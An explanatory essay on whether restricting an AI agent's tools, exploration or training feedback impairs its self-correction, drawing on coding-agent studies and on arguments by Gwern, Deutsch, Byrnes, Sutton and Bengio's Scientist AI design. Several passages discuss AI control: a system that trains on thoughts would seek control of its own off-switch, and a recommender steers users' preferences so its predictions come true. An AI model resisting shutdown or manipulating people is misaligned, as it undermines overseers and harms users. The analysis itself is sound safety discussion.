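# Does restricting an AI system's actions impair its ability to monitor and correct itself?

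## What can be restricted, and what self-correction requires

Many AI systems are now *agents*, which receive a goal and a set of tools, then search files, run programs or send messages until the job is done. An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and some of the text it produces serves as commands. Developers and operators limit what agents may do for safety, to save money, or because nobody has granted the permission. People also increasingly rely on agents to find and repair their own mistakes without help. A limit that prevents an agent from doing harm may also keep it from discovering that it was wrong.

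### Actions, observations and feedback

An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, receives an observation (a file's contents, a web page, an error message) and uses it to choose the next action. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a test of coding agents, records a repair job as a list of action-observation pairs, each containing a command to read, edit or test and its output. The *action space* is the set of actions a system can take, including tool calls, experiments and messages. A *restriction* is any limit on the action space, whether developers set it in training or operators set it in deployment, when the finished system is in use.

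An observation becomes feedback when it carries information about whether an earlier action was right. A failing test is feedback, but a list of file names usually isn't. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that tried to enter a departure airport but selected the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. One step later it recognised the problem, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. *External feedback* is information about correctness from outside the model, such as a test result, a measurement or a human reply. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model repairs its own answer by further reasoning, without external feedback.

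For example, an agent might write a function for a subscription service that takes a date and returns the same day one year later by adding one to the year. Given 29 February 2028, the function produces 29 February 2029, which does not exist. In some programming languages it then stops with an error message, but in others it returns 1 March. If the service needed a different date, that is a *silent error*, a failure that returns a plausible result and no error message. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* traces an outage of the company's cloud service to a similar fault, in a program that set security certificates to expire exactly one year after they were created.

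### Four kinds of restriction

The most familiar restrictions are limits on an agent's tools and permissions in deployment. An operator can let the agent read files but not run tests, or let it draft an e-mail but have a person send it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists limiting an agent's scope of action, its knowledge and how far ahead it plans among the ways to reduce its possible impact on the world. If a limit on tools or permissions has too many drawbacks, the operator can lift it the same day.

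Limits on exploration in training take effect earlier and last longer. *Exploration* means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens those that score well, developers may block costly or dangerous actions, or have the model learn only from recordings of what others did. Such recordings lack *on-policy data*, which is the data that the learner's own current behaviour produces, including its mistakes. For example, an agent that has studied only finished, working date functions has never seen its own code fail. If an operator later allows it to run tests, it may still choose them poorly.

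A developer can also keep the effects of a system's deployed outputs from serving as a training signal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model, the Predictor, that assigns probabilities to statements and pursues no goals of its own. Under its rule of *consequence-invariant training*, the training objective, the update procedure and the choice among saved versions must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what follows, or might follow, from the use of its answers. Suppose the Predictor gives a date patch a 95% chance of working, and the patch fails. No update may penalise the Predictor for the trouble that followed, but if someone observes the failure, it may enter the dataset of a later training run as an ordinary record of something that happened. Calling this a limit on the action space stretches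 the term a little, since the Predictor can give the same answers as before but can no longer use them as trials to learn from.

Developers can also restrict reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, by capping its length or setting rules for its content or form. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of tool-using agents, gave its reasoning models a budget of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for thinking. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) restricted form instead. It treats each piece of reasoning as an action and changes only the action space, requiring the model to produce one complete observation, calculation or deduction at a time. Across eight open models, this restriction made it easier for a model to find the faulty step in its own reasoning, and the models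 corrected 34% more of their wrong solutions than with the same procedure on unstructured text. An outside checker had told the models which solutions were wrong, so the gain was in finding and repairing errors, not in noticing that a solution was wrong.

### The four steps of self-correction

In *self-monitoring*, a system checks its own outputs, actions and beliefs for errors. *Error detection* means noticing that something is wrong, whether or not anyone repairs it. *Error correction* means revising a wrong output, action or belief to remove the error. Going from self-monitoring to error correction takes four steps: detect, locate, revise and confirm. To fix the date function, the agent must notice that leap-day renewals go wrong, find the line that adds one to the year, write a better rule, and check that the new rule works without breaking renewals on the other 365 days.

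Published divisions are similar to this one. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) lists the usual stages of automated program repair as localization, reproduction (making the failure happen on demand), repair and validation. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates detection, localization and correction. Confirming is in a sense detection repeated on the new version, but it is a separate step here because it often needs more access. An agent can suspect a fault from reading alone, but may need to run the program to show that the fault is gone. For a full check, the criterion in *SWE-Touch* requires that every test that failed before now passes and every test that passed before still passes.

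In practice, a model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. Li asked three models to judge and then correct their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, apparently by solving the problems again and getting the right answer. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern recurs in newer agents. Of the 1,403 errors that Duan and colleagues catalogued in computer and web tasks, agents recovered from 725 by themselves. In 172 of those cases, they recovered by carrying on with the task, and nothing in the record showed that they had recognised the error. The four steps therefore describe what has to get done, and an agent sometimes does one of them by luck.

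How hard it is to locate an error depends on what the system can look at. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls locating errors the binding constraint for models that review their own reasoning, because they can repair an error once someone tells them where it is but cannot reliably find it themselves. By contrast, in *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave coding agents lists of suspect places in the code, drawn up by six specialised methods. The success rate fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, though never by more than 4.45 percentage points. Describing the bug's cause helped more than giving its location alone, probably because an agent with access to the whole codebase can find the place itself but doesn't know why the code there is wrong.

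### Errors visible from inside and from outside

A model can detect some errors using only material it already has. If it writes that 2028 is a leap year and two lines later gives February 2028 only 28 days, it can find the contradiction by rereading carefully. It can catch a slip in arithmetic the same way. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a small classifier that read a model's internal state and flagged 178 genuine arithmetic errors, with 22 false alarms. But when the researchers prompted the model to recheck the flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

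Other errors can be found only by comparing the work with the world. For example, whether a subscription that began on 29 February should renew on 28 February or 1 March depends on the contract, the law, or what the company told its customers. Whichever date a function returns, it can be internally consistent and run without an error message, so finding out whether the date is right takes outside evidence, such as a document, a customer's answer or a rejected payment.

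Permission to read sounds like the mildest of permissions, but it lets an agent catch more of its errors by reasoning. Once the agent can open the contract template, for example, it can notice that the wrong renewal date contradicts the template.

The psychologist James Reason draws a related distinction in human error. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of his work, a slip is a failure to carry out a plan, while a mistake is an inadequate plan, which is much harder to detect and can go unnoticed for long periods. Li suggests something similar for language models. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's failures but only 22% of those of the stronger DeepSeek model, which also corrected a smaller share of its errors. This is only a hypothesis, because DeepSeek made just 30 errors and the models classified their own failures. The two distinctions also don't match exactly,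 since a misread question is a mistake in Reason's sense even though the wording that would expose it is in plain view.

### The date function under four levels of access

Suppose an operator sets the agent's access at one of four levels. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

| Access | Detect | Locate | Revise | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | From a user's complaint, or by reasoning about the calendar | Only in code that the user pastes | As a suggestion for a person to apply | By rereading, or by asking the user |
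| Reading the files | Also by comparing code with documents | Anywhere in the code, including copies of the same fault | As a suggestion that fits the surrounding code | By rereading against the documents |
| Running tests on a copy | Also by making the failure happen | With the help of error messages | Directly, on the copy | By running it, as far as the tests and the copy are faithful |
| Changing the live system | Also from real renewals | With the help of live records | Directly, for real customers | By real use, once a leap day comes |

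Even at the lowest level, the agent can act by sending messages. Asking the user which renewal date the contract specifies may bring better feedback than any test. The third level adds *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and seeing what follows, rather than only observing the variable. The agent sets the copy's clock to 29 February 2028 and runs the function. Each trial is a *reversible action*, meaning that the agent can easily and fully undo its effects, here by throwing the copy away. Live access provides evidence that the copy lacks, such as a bank rejecting the new date. But it adds little to confirmation for this fault, because the next real leap day is in 2028, and an agent that moved the live clock forward to avoid the wait might charge customers for renewals they did not owe.

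Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured the gap between the two middle levels on 200 real bugs from public Python projects. They ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, once with full freedom to run code and once with instructions not to run the projects' tests and without the software those tests need. The agents could read and edit files in both conditions. On average, they fixed 69.75% of the bugs with execution and 68.5% without it. On bugs that Claude Code solved both ways, it edited a correct file in 97.4% of cases with execution and 98.3% without. The ban removed most of the confirm step but left locating and revising almost intact.

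Losing a step made little difference largely because the agents' own tests were poor at detecting failed fixes. Among the bugs that an agent failed to fix under either condition and had run tests on after editing, Claude Code had seen at least one of its tests pass in 65 of 80 cases, and Codex in all 52. The small gap warrants caution. Every bug came with a written description, so a human had already detected it. The gap also grew to four points, 63% against 67%, when the researchers blocked test commands outright for Claude Code on half of the bugs, and samples of 100 are too small to rule out a modest loss.

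The tests an agent is allowed to run may be ones it wrote itself. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports results from 449 repair tasks in which a model generated the tests. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed, 50 failed other tests that the evaluators had withheld. Generated tests can share the misreading behind the patch. For example, an agent that wrongly believes renewals belong on 1 March will write a function that returns 1 March and a test that expects it. *ExecCritic* (2026) finds that feedback from generated tests can help or harm a repair, depending on the quality of the tests.

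A restriction can also impair an agent's ability to work around a problem it has noticed. Kraishan made tools fail during multi-step tasks, in some trials by reporting a needed tool as unavailable. Across all failures with an explicit error message, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool was unavailable, they seldom had trouble noticing the problem but had difficulty finding another way to finish the task. They reached the end state of an undisturbed run only 39.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% agreement between two undisturbed runs.

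The question is now which restrictions remove which steps, and whether other means can make up for the loss. One view is that a system needs freedom to act because it can discover its errors only by trying things. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that a predictor can be accurate, and cautious where the evidence is thin, without acting in the world. A third view is that giving a system more possible actions can weaken its self-correction. *ComplexMCP* (2026) offers one sign of this, reporting that several models succeeded less often as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

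## The case that self-correction needs freedom of action

People who hold that a system must be free to act in order to correct itself mean different kinds of freedom. Some mean the freedom to run experiments and change things in the world. Others mean only the freedom to choose what to study, how long to work on a problem, or which ideas to consider. An operator could grant most of the second kind to an agent with no access to anything outside its own computer.

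### An agent can always decline to act

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays good routes but leaves the driving to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen calls such a system a Tool AI and calls a system that acts on its own an Agent AI. Gwern argues that agents will be better at inference and learning, and more useful to their owners.

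The core of the argument is very short. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except answering questions. Where other actions are useless it can therefore match the tool, and where they help it can do better. In symbols, call a complete rule for what to do in every situation a policy, π, and let V(π) be its average score. The set A of policies open to the agent includes every policy in T, the set open to the tool, so

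$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, and training may not find them. Suppose the best agent policy scores 90 and the best tool policy scores 80. Training might fall 5 points short of the best tool policy but 20 points short of the best agent policy, because there are more agent policies to search through. The trained tool would then score 75 and the trained agent 70.

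According to Gwern, the argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough future for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its losses. The argument also assumes that the agent's trials do not spoil the evidence it learns from.

Agents today don't always learn to ignore useless actions. In *ComplexMCP*, irrelevant tools made some models perform worse, even though the models could have ignored them. More training might fix this. Gwern concedes that extra choices make a system harder to build and require more computation and sometimes more data, but expects better performance in the long run. An operator has to decide about the current agent, which may be far from the point where extra choices help.

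The downside of exploration depends on how much work the agent handles and where it explores. An agent that handles subscription renewals might have ten extra actions, all useless, and need to try each one 20 times before ruling it out. Those 200 trials would be 20% of its work if it handles 1,000 renewals, but only 0.02% if it handles a million. Each trial would use a little computing time on a copy of the system, but might charge a customer twice on the live one.

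The hardest of these questions is whether a system's actions spoil the evidence it needs to correct itself, as Gwern's own examples show. So many drivers follow Google Maps' routes that the directions change the traffic. When a side street jams, the traffic record alone may not show whether the street is slow or the directions sent too many cars down it. Gwern also describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. According to its lead developer, the new system did so well partly because it could lead users "toward a different state". That may be good for business, but a recommender that is wrong about what people like can also make its predictions come true by changing what they like. Its prediction errors then shrink without any correction to the system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom,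 whom Gwern cites, raises the same worry about a system that only answers questions, since it could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling whatever they are about.

Taking actions away doesn't remove this problem, since Google Maps has it despite only displaying routes for people to follow. Careless actions can make the evidence harder to interpret, but an agent may also have a remedy that a pure tool lacks. It can send a randomly chosen group of drivers another way and compare them with the rest. A controlled trial like this is often the best way to separate the effect of its directions from the condition of the road. Gwern assumes that Google constantly runs randomised tests of roughly this kind on its users.

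### How much of the gain needs the outside world

The inequality alone is a weak reason to expect much from agents. Most of Gwern's essay supports the more specific claim that a system draws better conclusions when it chooses its own data and computations. The choices Gwern lists require very different kinds of access.

| Where the system chooses | Examples | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to store in memory | Its own processing time and memory |
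| In training | Which examples to study, how large an adjustment to make after an error | The training data and settings |
| In the design of the model | The number of layers and how they connect | Computers for test runs |
| In collecting data | Which new examples to have labelled | Someone or something that answers its questions |
| In the environment | Which experiments to run, which moves to explore | A simulator, a laboratory or a live system |

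Only the last row can involve power over the outside world, and even there a simulator is sometimes enough. Some of the largest gains come from the rows above it. Suppose a rule gives "no" below some unknown point between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it, and a learner wants to find that point to within a distance ε. If it receives answers for randomly chosen numbers, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them. If it can choose the numbers, which doesn't require changing anything in the outside world, it can repeatedly ask about the middle of the remaining range and discard the half that the answer rules out. This takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For a precision of one thousandth, that is about 10 questions instead of about 1,000. Gwern gives the same two rates, citing a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

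AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, had to learn partly by playing. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in recorded human games, then had it play against itself. Gwern notes that networks trained only on human games could have serious trouble with a "ladder", a long chase across the board, because good players rarely continue a hopeless one and the records therefore contain few examples. A program that plays its own games encounters such positions and learns to handle them. AlphaGo's exploration affected the outcome of its games, but all of it took place on a simulated board.

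Gwern points out that a large collection of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection would have nothing to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, observes how it fails and tries again can make progress. Simulation may not be enough for this, because if the simulator gets friction wrong, some of the attempts have to involve a real arm and a real object.

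Gwern also argues that if a system can't check its answers by acting, people must check them, and they check less as they come to trust the system. He compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking, and adds that the human raters who help train language models easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong. A restriction can therefore shift error correction to people who are getting worse at it. This is a good reason to give an agent access to tests, but a weaker reason to let it act on the live system, where a tired reviewer would also miss more of its mistakes.

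### Conjecture and criticism

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people learn by guessing explanations and then criticising them. There are more ways to be wrong than to be right, so most guesses are wrong at first, and a mind that works by guessing must be able to correct itself. Adjusting the probabilities of ideas it already has is not enough, because the right idea may not be among them. Nobody can fix the test of success in advance either, because objectives are also ideas, and the search for a better explanation may show that they were wrong.

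It follows, Deutsch argues, that nobody can know beforehand which ideas a correction will require. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that creates explanations as people do. He concludes, "To an AGI, the whole space of ideas must be open."

The date function from the previous section illustrates his point. Suppose a programmer tells the agent that leap-day subscriptions renew on 1 March and scores its work with tests that require that date, but the contract specifies 28 February. The error is now in the objective. The agent may find it if it can treat its instructions as one more guess; otherwise, it will keep improving a function that does the wrong thing.

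Deutsch's evidence comes mostly from prehistory. Humans had capable brains for hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing changed, and he attributes this to cultures that raised children to be unable to depart from tradition. But he is inferring what went on in people's minds from how slowly their tools changed, and there are other explanations, such as populations being too small to produce many new ideas. Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor, and compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world of its day, but a single city is weak evidence for such a general claim.

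Deutsch doesn't apply the argument to the AI of his time. He says that every advance in its capabilities came from narrowing what programs could "think" about. Chess engines improved after Alan Turing's 1948 design because programmers kept finding better ways to confine the search to promising moves. Narrowing helps when the goal and the constraints are fixed, but it hinders a program that has to look for a better goal under constraints that nobody knows yet. Today's coding agents do both kinds of work. Repairing a function until it passes an agreed set of tests is a lot like chess, while asking whether the tests are right is closer to what Deutsch describes.

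One objection to Deutsch's argument is that no mind can consider every idea, as he himself says. Any thinker has to narrow the search, and outside help can be useful, as it was when Samanta and colleagues made models reason in complete, separate steps. Deutsch could answer that such a rule limits the form of a thought, not its content. He could also say that a thinker may ignore most ideas as long as it picks its own shortcuts and can drop them when they fail. I think that answer works, but it also shows that the argument has little to do with tools.

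An agent that is not allowed to run tests can still suspect that its code or its instructions are wrong. In Deutsch's terms, it loses less than an agent that has every tool but is forbidden to question the specification. Tools matter indirectly in his account, because criticism sometimes needs an experiment. Argument alone cannot establish, for example, how a particular bank's server treats 29 February. But the agent could criticise its guess just as well using the result of a test that someone else ran.

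Deutsch also accepts a risk that many developers would not, which is that a program that chooses its own objectives may choose ones its developers dislike. According to an editorial note before the essay, several other contributors to the same book would consider his proposal dangerous. Deutsch thinks that AGIs should have the same rights as people and that, if raised in an open society, they would have no inherent tendency to violence.

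### Learning which thoughts pay off

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made a more mechanical argument in online discussions under the name "RL-on-thoughts" (RL is short for reinforcement learning). He compares inventing concepts to winning a video game. At each point the thinker has many possible moves, such as trying an analogy or asking whether a pattern holds more generally, and each move changes which moves are possible next. Early hints may suggest that a line of thought is good, but the thinker can be certain only in hindsight. Byrnes concludes that the only reliable method is to try many lines of thought and learn from experience which kinds are fruitful. An AI that invents concepts at a human level would therefore need a learning system that rewards thoughts, including changes to the AI's own picture of the world.

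None of this requires physical movement. Byrnes's example is a person lying still in bed who has an idea and rethinks something that had seemed settled. Psychologists study the same ability. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, reviews how people can learn without new observations by explaining things to themselves, running mental simulations and drawing analogies, and extends the point to AI.

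Byrnes expects limits on how far developers can avoid this kind of training by splitting the work into narrow tasks, so that no part of the system has to search freely for ideas. In his engineering work, the best answer to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away once the team understood what the users really needed. A subsystem that knew only about the laser would never have found the answer. His example of a task that seems hard to divide is Claude Shannon's invention of information entropy in 1948. Nobody had the concept before Shannon, so nobody could have divided up the work of inventing it. This argument is convincing for work of that sort, but weaker for ordinary repairs, which people divide up all the time.

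The claim that trial and error is the *only* reliable method rests on the comparison with games, and Byrnes offers no experiment to support it. There is good evidence, though, that the method works. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) quotes the developers of the language model DeepSeek, who found that with the right incentives the model developed its own problem-solving strategies, without being taught how to solve each problem. Where a program can check the final answers, rewarding a correct answer also strengthens the reasoning that led to it. A new concept has no known answer to check against, so it's less clear what should supply the reward.

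In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes considers an AI that can think freely but never learns from the effects of its actions. In Karnofsky's training scheme, which he discusses, the AI works in isolation, perhaps for hours and with a saved copy of the internet, and then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes judges how sensible the proposal looks before anyone carries it out, and only that judgement trains the AI. Byrnes grants that the AI could still learn to think well. It would even learn to notice what it was confused about, because thinking harder about those points would improve its proposals.

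However, Byrnes expects the AI to be bad at seeking information. Suppose it is designing a laser sensor and asks to buy a safety standard for $225 because it isn't certain how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really uncertain, so training favours requests that look helpful to the auditor, which are not always the ones that would clear up the AI's confusion. The AI in this example has lost no tools and can get the document if the auditor approves, but it isn't rewarded if the document turns out to be useful. Byrnes is predicting how future systems will behave, and he says he is still concerned that there are good counter-arguments to his complaints.

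Byrnes regards training that rewards thoughts as both necessary for inventing concepts and really dangerous, and he does not conclude that developers should do it. He argues that a system that sets itself subgoals, plans ahead and learns which of its thoughts are productive would by default work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it reach its goals.

### Variation, evaluation and retention

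In his recorded 2026 speech *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes discovery as trying many things, seeing which ones work and keeping the best. He calls these steps variation, evaluation and selective retention, and finds them in natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. He thinks generative AI lacks evaluation. A language model that has only learned to imitate examples has plenty of variation, because chance plays a part in each word it produces, but imitation has given it no way to evaluate the results as it produces them. It therefore can't tell which novelties to keep, and loses good ideas along with bad ones.

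Sutton credits earlier writers, including the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. Campbell's theory set off an argument among philosophers and psychologists that lasted half a century, according to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021). Sutton avoids part of that argument by not insisting that variation is wholly blind. He says that a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, but that the scientist must be somewhat uncertain where the answer lies, or finding it would not be a discovery.

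Li's results suggest that a language model can evaluate its own output to some extent, since GPT-3.5 recognised most of its own errors. That doesn't quite refute Sutton, because his claim is about pure imitators and GPT-3.5's developers had also trained it on human ratings. Few of the models people use today are pure imitators, and Sutton allows that some language models have additions that take them beyond the limits of pure imitation.

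The additions are often what Sutton asks for. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers supplies evaluation, because a program can confirm that a proof is valid or that code passes its tests. Sutton counts AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, the coding agent Claude Code and AlphaProof among the systems capable of true discovery. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not need to act on anything outside the proof checker.

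The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that it remains open how far this extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks. Even on testable tasks, a reward can carry little information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and leave a detailed record of tool calls, reasoning and error messages. Standard training reduces the whole attempt to one number. That number can show that the agent failed but not where or why, so the agent loses the evidence it would need to locate its error.

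An agent may also correct a mistake today and repeat it tomorrow if nothing in the model has changed. Sutton says that neural networks tend to lose their ability to learn as training goes on, because their variation comes mainly from the random numbers they start with. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives a little-used unit new random values. An operator could allow this freedom to change the model itself while keeping every limit on tools.

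Silver and Sutton want agents to have considerably more than a proof checker. They argue that an agent that learns to reason from human examples inherits human mistakes. An agent trained this way three hundred years ago would have reasoned about a physical problem in Newton's terms, and one trained a thousand years ago would have reasoned in religious terms. People moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without the same contact with reality, they write, an agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

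The history supports only the weaker conclusion that somebody had to run the experiments, since most physicists who gave up Newton's picture did so after reading about experiments that others had done. Silver and Sutton have a better argument about rewards. When an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate that sound-looking advice doesn't work. But the assistant in this example only gives advice. The user acts and a wearable device takes the measurements, so the agent gets its feedback with hardly any power of its own.

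Their strongest evidence also comes from closed worlds. They list successes in chess, Go, poker and video games, but acknowledge that agents of this kind did not move from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. They expect that to change soon because agents can use computers as people do. This is still a forecast, though the progress of coding agents since then gives it some support.

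Sutton and Deutsch disagree about goals. Sutton wants people to give AI systems explicit goals, because evaluation requires a goal. Deutsch thinks a stream of rewards set from outside would be "poison" to a creative mind, because the goal itself may need correcting. Both worries apply to the date function. Without a test, the agent can't tell whether its function works, and if the test checks for the wrong date, more practice will only make the agent better at producing the wrong date. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward during training, so that people can correct a badly chosen goal. The agent would then correct its own methods but still depend on a person to start correcting its goal.

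### What each argument would have an operator permit

None of these arguments shows that the subscription agent needs unlimited access to the live billing system. Gwern's supports letting it choose which files to read, how long to think and which dates to try on a copy of the system. It supports live trials only where a copy can't give the answer and the company can tolerate the mistakes. Deutsch's supports leaving the agent free to conclude that the specification is wrong and to say so, a permission that no list of tools includes. Byrnes's concerns training more than deployment. It implies that the agent should have practised pursuing its own lines of thought, with some reward for the useful ones, though he thinks this practice is itself a risk. Sutton's supports giving the agent a way to distinguish good functions from bad ones and a way to retain what it learns. Silver and Sutton would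 add a record of what happened to real renewals, which the agent could learn from even if a person had approved every one.

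## The case that an accurate predictor need not act

Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps shows that a system can be useful while leaving the acting to people, but a route planner answers only one kind of question. The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer questions about almost anything without acting. Its best-known advocate, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

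### Two of the three pillars of agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and its freedom in choosing among them. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that classifies X-rays purely by the evidence has no preference among diagnoses, but it would gain one if its developers arbitrarily gave one diagnosis double weight.

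The Scientist AI is based on the argument that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Removing one should therefore be enough, but the design limits both goals and actions in case one of the limits fails. Training aims to prevent goals from forming, and the system's only action is to output its best estimate of a probability. This goes further than taking away tools, because an agent without tools can still write "please check the contract" when something looks wrong, while the Scientist AI, on its own, can only give a probability closer to 50%.

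### The Bayesian posterior

The system's training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that each possible theory deserves in the light of the data. For a theory θ and data D,

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, 2^{-L(\theta)}$$

Here P(D | θ) is the probability that the theory gave to the data, and L(θ) is the theory's length in bits. The second factor is the *prior*, the weight a theory has before any data, and it favours short theories. Suppose that under one theory a bank's server moves every 29 February date to 1 March, and that a rival theory with an exception for yearly subscriptions takes 10 more bits to write down. The rival starts with 1/1,024 of the first theory's weight. If every relevant record is twice as probable under the rival, ten records make their weights equal and twenty put the rival ahead by about a thousand to one. The system has then corrected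 its first guess without doing anything to the bank, although it could do this only because somebody kept the records.

To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. This guards against a common fault of ordinary training. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a patch is certain to charge customers twice and the other predicts that it won't. An ordinary network may by chance learn only the second theory and give no warning, whereas averaging gives a 50% chance of double charging.

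### What is true and what somebody wrote

Most training text records what people said, and people make mistakes and lie. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore requires *contextualization*, which converts the training data to separate facts from claims. It treats direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements as facts, and records nearly everything else as communication acts, with their sources and dates. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

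Suppose the code of the subscription service contains this comment:

> Leap-day subscriptions renew on 1 March.

After conversion it might read:

> A programmer's comment in the billing code, dated 4 May 2026, stated: "Leap-day subscriptions renew on 1 March."

The converted record is true even if the comment is wrong. The truth of the comment becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer because the data do not show it directly. The *Explainer* proposes statements that might explain a record, such as "the programmer misread the contract". Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. The Predictor, a neural network, then assigns a probability to each proposal. The system can therefore treat a specification as one more claim that may be wrong, which is part of what Deutsch asks for.

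The conversion can also introduce errors. If it labels a false comment as a fact, the Predictor is trained to treat the comment as certain. According to the 2026 paper, such errors should be rare. The paper recommends data-quality checks, but it sets out requirements for the conversion, not a finished algorithm. The meaning of a latent variable might also drift. For example, "The contract specifies 28 February" could come to track what programmers usually write about contracts. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named this problem of drift. He had reasons to think it would not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the system's use of words with an ordinary language model's.

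### Training that ignores consequences

Call the Predictor Q, the fixed dataset of n records Dₙ, and the posterior that follows from the prior and those records Pₙ. The training objective J measures how far Q is from Pₙ:

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

The target, Pₙ, depends only on the prior and the dataset Dₙ, so nothing that happens after release can change it. Developers may compare checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by scores computed from Dₙ, but not by errors measured after deployment. Suppose two checkpoints fit the data equally well, but one's forecasts come true more often because people act on them. A developer who chose that checkpoint for its accuracy after deployment would be selecting for influence over events.

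The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasts that differ from Pₙ, not for outcomes that people dislike. Events after release can affect it only through the records of a later run, as with the failed date patch described earlier. Bengio adds in his talk that training must not reward a reduction in *anticipated* future errors either, because a system could reduce them by giving biased forecasts that lead its engineers to provide more computing power.

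The 2026 paper also states the rule as a symmetry. Imagine relabelling future chance events, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every coin toss to come, while leaving the past and all prior probabilities as they were. Call this relabelling σ, and let T(Q → Q′) be the probability that a training update turns Predictor Q into Predictor Q′. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

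$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q')$$

An update rule that favoured Predictors for causing heads would treat the relabelled case differently and so violate the equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify this property by testing the system's behaviour, and that the exact relation between the equation and the plain-language rule needs more study.

### How the system could find an error

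The simplest way to correct the Predictor's errors is through the data. Suppose the dataset records that a program returned "1 March", and the Predictor gave that output a 5% chance. Under a logarithmic penalty, a common choice, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 50%. Training then changes the network to reduce the loss. The system doesn't have to act for this to work, but it corrects only errors that can be found by comparing predictions with the records.

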